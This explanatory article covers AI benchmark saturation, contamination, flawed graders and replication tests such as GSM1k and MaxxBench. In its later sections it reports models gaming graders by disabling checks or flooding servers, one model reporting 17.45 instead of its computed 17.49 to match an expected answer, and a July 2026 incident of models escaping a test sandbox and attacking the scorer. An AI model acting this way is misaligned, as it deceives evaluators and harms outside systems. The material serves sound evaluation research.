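# What a saturated AI benchmark shows: adversarial tests, moving goalposts and safety thresholds

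## What does it mean for a benchmark to be saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items that a system gets right. Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a 25-year slump in AI research to poor results on a speech-transcription benchmark in 1987, and the field's revival to a neural network's win on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark in 2012.

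A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish between them. People then tend to disagree about whether the models have gained the ability that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure or have only become good at that particular test.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair, became a clear case of this dispute in 2026. Each of its 500 items is based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write the fix. An item counts as solved only if the changed code passes every hidden test. OpenAI had selected the 500 items itself, but in February it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Every leading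 model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some items. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

Two months later Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The company acknowledged some signs of memorization but said that memorization did not explain the gain. Its researchers removed the items that looked most likely to be memorized, which made up between 8% and 15% of each of three SWE-bench variants. The new model's lead then shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

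This did not settle the matter. OpenAI had audited 138 items that one of its older models often failed, and found serious defects in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem text never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 items per run, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Its score of 93.9% is consistent with several explanations. The model may have guessed what the tests wanted or remembered the original fixes, or the auditors may have judged the items too harshly.

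### From a score to an ability

Machine learning researchers have long split their data in two to guard against systems that merely remember. As Moritz Hardt's book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes it, developers may use the training set in any way they like, but use the test set only to rank the results. Because the test items are held out of training, they can show whether an ability extends to new cases. This safeguard is less reliable for language models because they learn from huge collections of public text, which may include the benchmark's own items and answers (a problem known as contamination).

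Even with a clean split, a score of 92% doesn't by itself show that a model can do the kind of work being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, about which the benchmark's creators then make a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The benchmark's construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence for the claim.

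Suppose a model scores 92% on a mathematics benchmark. We can conclude that it solved 92% of the items only if the scoring rule marks right answers as correct, and on SWE-bench Verified the rule often marked them wrong. We can expect the model to do about as well on other problems of the same kind only if the items are new to it and a fair sample of that kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American contest that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

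Going from "it solves such problems" to "it can reason mathematically" requires a further assumption, that the problems test all of that ability and little else. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses two terms from validity theory for the ways this can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, and construct irrelevance means that something else, such as skill with the answer format, affects the score. The final step, from the test to real work, assumes that working conditions resemble the test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether someone did the job well.

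Theorists differ on what would make this chain of inferences sound, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes several accounts. The inferential account, which the psychologist Samuel Messick advanced in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, bases validity on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation and use. The nomological account, which the paper's title favours, requires scores to correlate with measures of other abilities in the pattern that a theory predicts. The inferential account fits the SWE-bench dispute fairly well because it allows a benchmark to support a modest claim (one model repairs more Python bugs than another) without supporting a broader one.

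Many benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with such evidence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticizes researchers for reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities. One standard statistical method for extracting abilities from a large table of scores produces a dominant factor that, in Kearns's analysis, seems to reflect model size.

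### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the top-performing models. Such a benchmark can't rank those models, let alone prove that they have an ability. The definition has two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models tie well below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant instead. A stagnant benchmark can recover when a new kind of model arrives, and the slides for the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models that all outscore people may still differ measurably from one another.

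MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, has gone from difficult to saturated. According to Lee, the best model scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is about 93%.

On other benchmarks the ceiling is much harder to locate. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard solved between 76% and 80% of the items in April 2026. If the ceiling is 100%, those scores have stagnated short of it, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% in the same month suggests that higher scores were possible. But if the 82 or so defective items can't be solved honestly, the ceiling is near 84% and the same leaderboard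 is close to saturated. SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI first recommended, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

The scores bunch together because the best systems get the same result on many items. In the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), an item separates these systems most sharply when its difficulty is close to their level of ability, and items that all of them pass or all of them fail don't help rank them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified solve the same 285 items and fail the same 51, so their ranking depends on the other 164 of the 500.

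A test with no maximum score can also become saturated. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the collection, the tasks no longer give the estimate a clear upper bound. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

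### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number by comparing the gap between the first and fifth model with the noise one would expect in that gap. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores as fractions, and n for the number of items. The calculation has four steps:

- effective size: n_eff = n^0.5
- standard error of the gap: SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff ]
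- gap relative to noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

S lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the top models' scores are closer together relative to the standard error. The paper labels 0.7 and above "high" and 0.9 and above "very high". A benchmark of 1,000 items has an effective size of about 32. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, R is 0.28 and S is about 0.93. If the fifth-best model scores 80% instead, R rises to 1.40 and S drops to about 0.14, which counts as low.

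The square root in the first step is a convention. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and using the full n would make the largest show almost no noise. The choice greatly affects the result. With the full 1,000 items, the two-point gap between 92% and 90% gives an S of about 0.09, which moves the same leaderboard from "very high" to "low". When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept their label. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for judging whether either has passed a given threshold.

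The study covered 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from major AI developers' evaluation reports and highly cited papers. By the index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. In a regression on many properties, age and test size were the most consistent correlates of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less. The evidence on age is weaker than this suggests, because the raw trend (42.9% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% among those older than five) was not statistically significant. Part of the effect of size is built into the formula, since a larger n shrinks the standard error and so lowers S for any given gap. Citation counts were no longer associated with saturation after adjusting for age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers, and the four benchmarks with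 private test sets were about as saturated as the public ones.

The index measures only whether models can be told apart. It does not require a high score, because it takes the best observed result as the ceiling. On the 1,000-item benchmark, scores of 30% and 28% give an S of 0.97, which is higher than the S for 92% and 90%, even though a model that scores 30% has clearly not mastered the task. How a model got its answers does not affect the index either. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral, since on a valid benchmark it may simply mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and Reuel consider the worst case to be a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

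### Ties that come from the scoring rule

Models may also tie because of how a benchmark scores their work. Dong and colleagues examined benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Most of these benchmarks record only whether each attempt passed or failed. Dong and colleagues re-scored published results from several of them and concluded that much of the apparent saturation came from pass-or-fail scoring, and that the tasks could still distinguish between models.

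The paper's clearest example is ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 programming contests that have no single right answer and in which entrants compete for the best result. Its official score divides the top ten models into three tiers, and the data cannot separate models within a tier. When the same runs were regraded pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, the top ten fell into one tier, and a variant of the index S rose from 0.07 to 1.00. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and pass/fail grading did not record by how much.

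Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result split the newer models into two tiers, but left 89% of the older ones with zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead. For a result J, such as a speed or a contest score, the credit is log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base), where J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. A run at the baseline earns 0 and a run at the reference earns 1. If the reference is twice as fast as the baseline, a program four times as fast as the baseline earns 2. Credit is capped at 3 so that no single task can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, this rule produced two tiers among the top older models and three among the newer ones.

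Graded credit requires a measurable quantity behind the pass mark, and many tasks have none. Such a quantity was found in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and in none of the 30 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders, and graded credit made them much harder to tell apart. The top ten went from four tiers to three, and the variant of S rose from 0.10 to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points, while stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median entry's previously passing solutions.

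Where there is no natural quantity to measure, a benchmark's designers can still give partial credit against a list of criteria. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) does this for expert-written programming tasks in codebases the model has never seen. Four models that score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, span 34.8 points on this one. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the software that runs the models, so partial credit may explain only part of the spread.

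## How can a score rise without the ability behind it?

A model's score can rise because the model has become better at the task, or because information about the answers has reached it by another route. Researchers call such leakage contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five kinds:

- direct: the training data contain the items themselves, whether verbatim, translated or reworded
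- derivative: the items stayed private, but the model has read the documents behind them, such as the published case reports from which someone wrote a secret test of clinical genomics
- temporal: an item asks for a prediction, and the training data already include the outcome
- distributional: the items are new, but the training data contain so many of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning
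- acquired: the model finds the answers during the test itself

Scores can also rise without any leak if the test items contain clues, the grader is faulty, or evaluators put extra effort into one of the models being compared.

### Test items in pretraining data

Seeing a test many times in training can raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models with 10 copies or fewer, then jumped at around 100. The models had not learned mathematics from the copies, because their scores fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. The largest of these models had only 344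 million parameters and could hardly have solved such problems anyway, so the experiment can't show how memory and ability combine in a frontier model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported leaks in much larger models. It examined four public base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later training that produces an assistant. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and a new question, then cutting off its output after the answer. Qin and colleagues instead let each model continue until it reached the output limit. A base model will normally produce more questions in the same format, but it can't reproduce the next questions in the test set unless it has seen them. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in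 order. Each came with its reference solution, and the first included the original's misspelling "examble".

An item counted as leaked only if a single generated item contained the complete question, all of its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The comparison ignored capitals and spacing but allowed no paraphrases, renamed variables or alternative programs, even correct ones. Items already in the prompt did not count. These rules make accidental matches very unlikely, except on WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other, and all four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues do not treat those matches as evidence.

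They ran the probe on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's scores by marking every leaked item wrong while still counting it in the total. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
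| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked items receive zero credit. This scoring is conservative and surely too harsh, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item if it had never seen it. For instance, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, but only 3.66% of the items had not leaked, and the model solved all of those.

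On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. These figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked items correctly and about 86% of the others, a gap far smaller than the 74-point drop. The gap could understate the effect of the leak, since the model may have seen the other items too without reciting them, and such items still count toward the lower score. The study is strong evidence that ERNIE trained on the tests, but much weaker evidence about how well it would have done without that training.

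### Recalled fixes on SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, memory helped models pass items they could hardly have solved from the problem text alone. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 items in OpenAI's audit. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that the problem text did not give. For example, one item from the code-checking tool Pylint involves adding type hints to diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One item from the algebra library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other defects.

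GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One item, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem text did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning correctly mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Angulo and colleagues' scheme would class this as derivative contamination if the knowledge came from Django's public release notes, as OpenAI believes. Because the tests were faulty, knowledge of Django's history earned the model points for software repair.

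OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every item, for up to 15 turns each, and a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem text and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced a fix from a fragment of the description. OpenAI gives examples but no rate for each model, so its account shows that all three had seen some of the solutions but not how much this raised their scores.

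### Hidden grading rules learned in later training

After pretraining, developers often let a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that pass a grader. If those tasks come from a benchmark, the model can learn what the hidden tests check without reading them. In November 2026, R40 Research reported signs of this in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model. In 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

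Qin and colleagues repeated the probes on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. They first let the models work normally, and an AI judge looked for hidden rules that had appeared in neither the task nor the tool output. K3.1 Pro stated at least one on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) and K3 on 1 (1.6%). They then asked the models to list their instructions, and wrote the opening of the models' reasoning for them. K3.1 Pro now stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and K3 on 6 (9.1%). The figures from normal work are stronger evidence, since a model asked to list its instructions may invent some.

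Some matches could have come from sources other than the hidden tests. In a task to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader used for all four voices. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges, so this could be an informed guess. A task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain as a guess. The model considered an extra correction step, incorrectly wrote that its instructions forbade it, and left it out despite a doubt about the physics, and the grader accepted the result.

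### Benchmark-targeted training

A developer can also train on material made to resemble a benchmark without using the actual items, a practice called benchmaxxing. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how near-copies of test items affect scores. They worked mainly with Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, and trained it on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and just as much on the other half, whose items the model had not seen, even in rewritten form.

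If the model had become better at reasoning in general, it should also have improved on similar tests, but its accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, stayed flat. This is a weak control, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there (28%, against about 24% for guessing), so a modest gain in reasoning might not have shown up. The pattern was also different on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where rewritten items added about 7 points on the unseen half.

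Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data restate a benchmark item in other words. Rewritten items at that rate were enough to add 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR puzzles. Training on the texts in the corpus most similar to MuSR, which did not restate its items, barely changed the score. A developer may therefore gain points on a benchmark unintentionally by collecting more data.

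Deliberate targeting is difficult to prove from outside, but *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, offers suggestive evidence. LatchBio searched the reasoning from 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 for keywords. About 61% of the runs mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was built, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Grok 4.5. On one set of tasks LatchBio had removed all mention of grading, and K3 still referred to an evaluation in 29% of runs. In another run the model computed 17.49 but reported 17.45, to match its guess at the answer the test's designer intended.

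This looks like a habit learned from training against many graders. But keyword counts don't show which benchmarks the developer targeted, and other models may reason the same way without writing it down. K3's runs that showed this habit tended to score lower on LatchBio's own benchmarks. Modified tasks such as those in MaxxBench test for overfitting more directly.

### Clues in the items and faults in the grader

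The wording of some test questions reveals the answer. Qin and colleagues reprint a multiple-choice question from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, that begins "Stars are". Three of the options are warm lights that float, lights in the sky and things made out of nitrate. The fourth is "great balls of gas burning billions of miles away". Someone who saw only the options would probably pick the right one. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, but a model that can rule out two implausible options each time will average 50% without knowing any of the answers.

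In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model alter 100 multiple-choice questions by deleting parts, rewording them and adding irrelevant text. Another copy then answered from the altered versions alone. Several models scored higher this way than when they received a faithful copy of the question. Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments triggered recall of contaminated training data. But clues in the remaining answer options, or the chance to read several versions of one question, could also have raised the scores. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and with 100 questions a gain of a few points may be noise.

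A faulty grader can give a model credit for wrong or incomplete work, even when the model has done nothing improper. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so a partial fix could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to an AI-assisted review.

Other models exploit the grader. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found when it used a language model to search the logs of its own tests. NIST uses the term grader gaming for solutions that exploit a gap in the automatic scoring and score well without doing the intended task. On cybersecurity tasks, some models crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic instead of exploiting the weakness they were supposed to find.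 On coding tasks, some switched off the program's internal checks or added code just to satisfy the tests. Agents have more opportunities to do this than chatbots because, as NIST points out, the ability to run code opens up many unintended ways to finish a task.

According to weihaoqu's summary *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, researchers at UC Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task. They were deliberately looking for weaknesses, so their result shows how easily a system could fool these graders, but not how much of any published score came from doing so.

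### Answers found during the test

An agent can also come across the answers while it works. They may be in the folder it has been given. For example, a project's version history can contain the fix that the item asks for. If the agent has web access, it may find the benchmark itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six sets of medical questions, mostly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web before it answers. They distinguished three types of leak: search results that point to pages hosting the benchmark, a visited page that contains the question without its answer, and a visited page that contains both. On MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, the agent found the answer for nearly a quarter of the items. It got 97.5% of questions right when it had visited a page with both question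 and answer but no page with the question alone, compared with 84.4% when only the first type of leak had occurred. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another exam.

The effect on total scores was smaller than these rates suggest, at most about 4%, because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. This estimate assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Anthropic's corrections to its scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, are consistent with a small effect. For a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the system had reached by unintended means. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude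 Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 were still correct after the same check.

Cutting off internet access, the obvious remedy, may not contain a capable agent. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had been attacking the scorer. The operator had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, and a single incident doesn't show how common such escapes are.

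### Unequal elicitation

Even with clean items and a sound grader, a comparison between two models can mislead if one of them got more help. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Grok 4 of 25.4% unaided and 38.6% with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, reached 44.4%. A chart that compared that 44.4% with a rival's unaided score would exaggerate the difference between the underlying models.

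A score can also rise because the software around the model has improved. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* describes how the company tuned its coding tool for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An agent led by GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the tuning for 17 hours. Kimi K3 then scored 88.8% on the same benchmark, and Cline announced that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the cost. If Fable 5 ran without such tuning, the comparison is between a tuned system and an untuned one. The tool may also have adapted to those particular tasks, since Cline tuned it on the benchmark that supplied the final score.

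Independent testers often get lower scores than developers. NIST measured GPT-5 at 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI reported 74.9% when it announced the model. Differences in tools, budget or test items could explain the gap, but readers can seldom check which. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and only 13% stated the elicitation budget. That percentage is approximate because the coders often disagreed on how to apply the categories.

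### Detecting contamination

The oldest detection method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters miss reworded test items. Spiesberger and colleagues tried them, along with several newer methods, on training texts already identified as restating test items. No single method removed more than 6.5% of these texts, and all of them together removed 10.9% for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another. Exact copies can slip through too. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, until the team corrected the mistake. Outsiders could find this only because Olmo's data are public.

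Benchmark makers can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every benchmark file. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and a model that reproduces it was evidently trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and it misses copies without the string, such as a forum post about a single item.

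Investigators who can't see the training data have to look for signs of leaked test items in the model's behaviour. In a completion probe, they supply the first half of an item and see whether the model writes the second half word for word. Because the first half may contain enough information for a good guess, Qin and colleagues counted only complete items that were absent from the prompt. Their probe can still miss a leak, and they caution that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data were clean.

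Another trace is unusually low loss. Loss measures how improbable a text is according to the model, and it tends to be lower for text the model has trained on. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, a single copy of the MATH test set in the training data pushed the loss of almost every model below the level they estimated clean training could ever reach. Scores had barely moved even at 10 copies. Low loss can therefore reveal exposure that didn't raise the model's score. It can also occur without memorization, for instance when a text is predictable.

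These methods work poorly on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested 10 detectors on them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks, which raised its average score to 47.2%, against 38.4% for a model given the same kind of training without the leaked answers. A detector based on loss ranked a question the model had seen above an unseen one 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

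Next, the researchers briefly trained the contaminated model on clean questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. The loss detector's score fell to 61.3%, and with more training it approached 50%. The model still benefited from the leaked answers, averaging 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for an uncontaminated model after the same training. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the detector's drop to clipping, a common technique that limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping made the model's confidence on seen and unseen questions more alike. Without it, the detector's score fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

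Contamination at the end of training was even harder to find. The researchers took models that could already reason and trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, while almost all the detectors stayed near chance. The model had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, much as Olmo 3 improved on MuSR puzzles it had never seen. A detector that compares seen with unseen items from the same benchmark therefore has almost no difference to detect.

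## Do high scores hold up on fresh versions of the same test?

Researchers can check whether a benchmark score reflects a wider ability by giving the model a fresh version of the benchmark and comparing the two scores. They don't need to see the model's training data. Some write new items using the original method, and others alter the old items, for example by changing one requirement of a programming task. The score should stay about the same if the model has learned to do the task, and drop if it has memorized particular items.

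A model may score lower on a fresh version because it memorized the original items or because the new items are harder. Testing a control model that cannot have trained on the benchmark, such as one released before the benchmark existed, helps separate these explanations. If the control's score also falls, the new items are probably harder, and the size of its drop suggests by how much.

Suppose a suspect model scores 80% on the original test and 70% on the fresh one, while a clean control scores 60% and 58%. The suspect dropped 10 points and the control dropped 2, so the excess drop is 8 points. This subtraction assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points. If they lower both scores by the same fraction instead, the suspect should score 77.3% on the fresh test, and the excess is 7.3 points. The two methods differ more when the models are further apart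 in ability. Some of the excess could also be due to chance. With 1,000 items in each version, and treating the four scores as independent, the 8-point excess has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle competitions

The best-known replication, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the latter a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models that did best on the old tests mostly did best on the new ones, and a gain on an old test usually went with an even larger gain on the new one. If the leading models had ranked highest because of years of tuning against the old test, they should have lost the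 most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder and the models handled them poorly.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. Competitors submit many times, see how each attempt scores on one held-out set, and adjust their systems. The organizers then use a second set, only once, to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. When both sets come from the same pool of data, neither should be harder, so the comparison hardly needs a control.

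Both studies give some reason to trust scores on a test that many people reuse, as long as its answers stay out of the training data. Kaggle competitors saw only their scores on the held-out set. A language model may have been trained on the questions and answers, so these results don't offer its developers the same reassurance.

### A replica of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) carried out this kind of replication for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems modelled on GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed, which cut the set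 from 2,108 to 1,419. After a further quality audit, the team dropped more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, since models find bigger numbers harder.

The team checked in three ways that the replica was no harder than the original:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
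- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have seen GSM8K, scored about the same on both.

The last check is the clean control described above, but it is weak because these old models solve very few such problems, so their scores had little room to drop. The human results are more informative and show no sign that GSM1k is harder.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, as did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The scores of the frontier models of the day, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, barely dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better. These patterns held when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt and the worked examples in it.

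Memorization explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Other causes account for most of the variation, and could include training on problems made to resemble GSM8K.

Frontier models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for only its largest model. The argument is plausible but rests on a single model. If it is right, a frontier model may have trained on a benchmark and still show no drop on a replica, because it could solve the problems without the leaked answers.

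A model whose score drops on a fresh test may still be able to do the task. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters.

### Altered coding tasks and new office tasks

GSM1k tested models from 2024 on arithmetic. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, tests coding agents on altered tasks instead of new ones. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Lo and Lo reported that small changes of this kind sharply reduced many agents' scores.

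Qin and colleagues reran the comparison on two Chinese models for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*:

| Result | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original 89 tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered 89 tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

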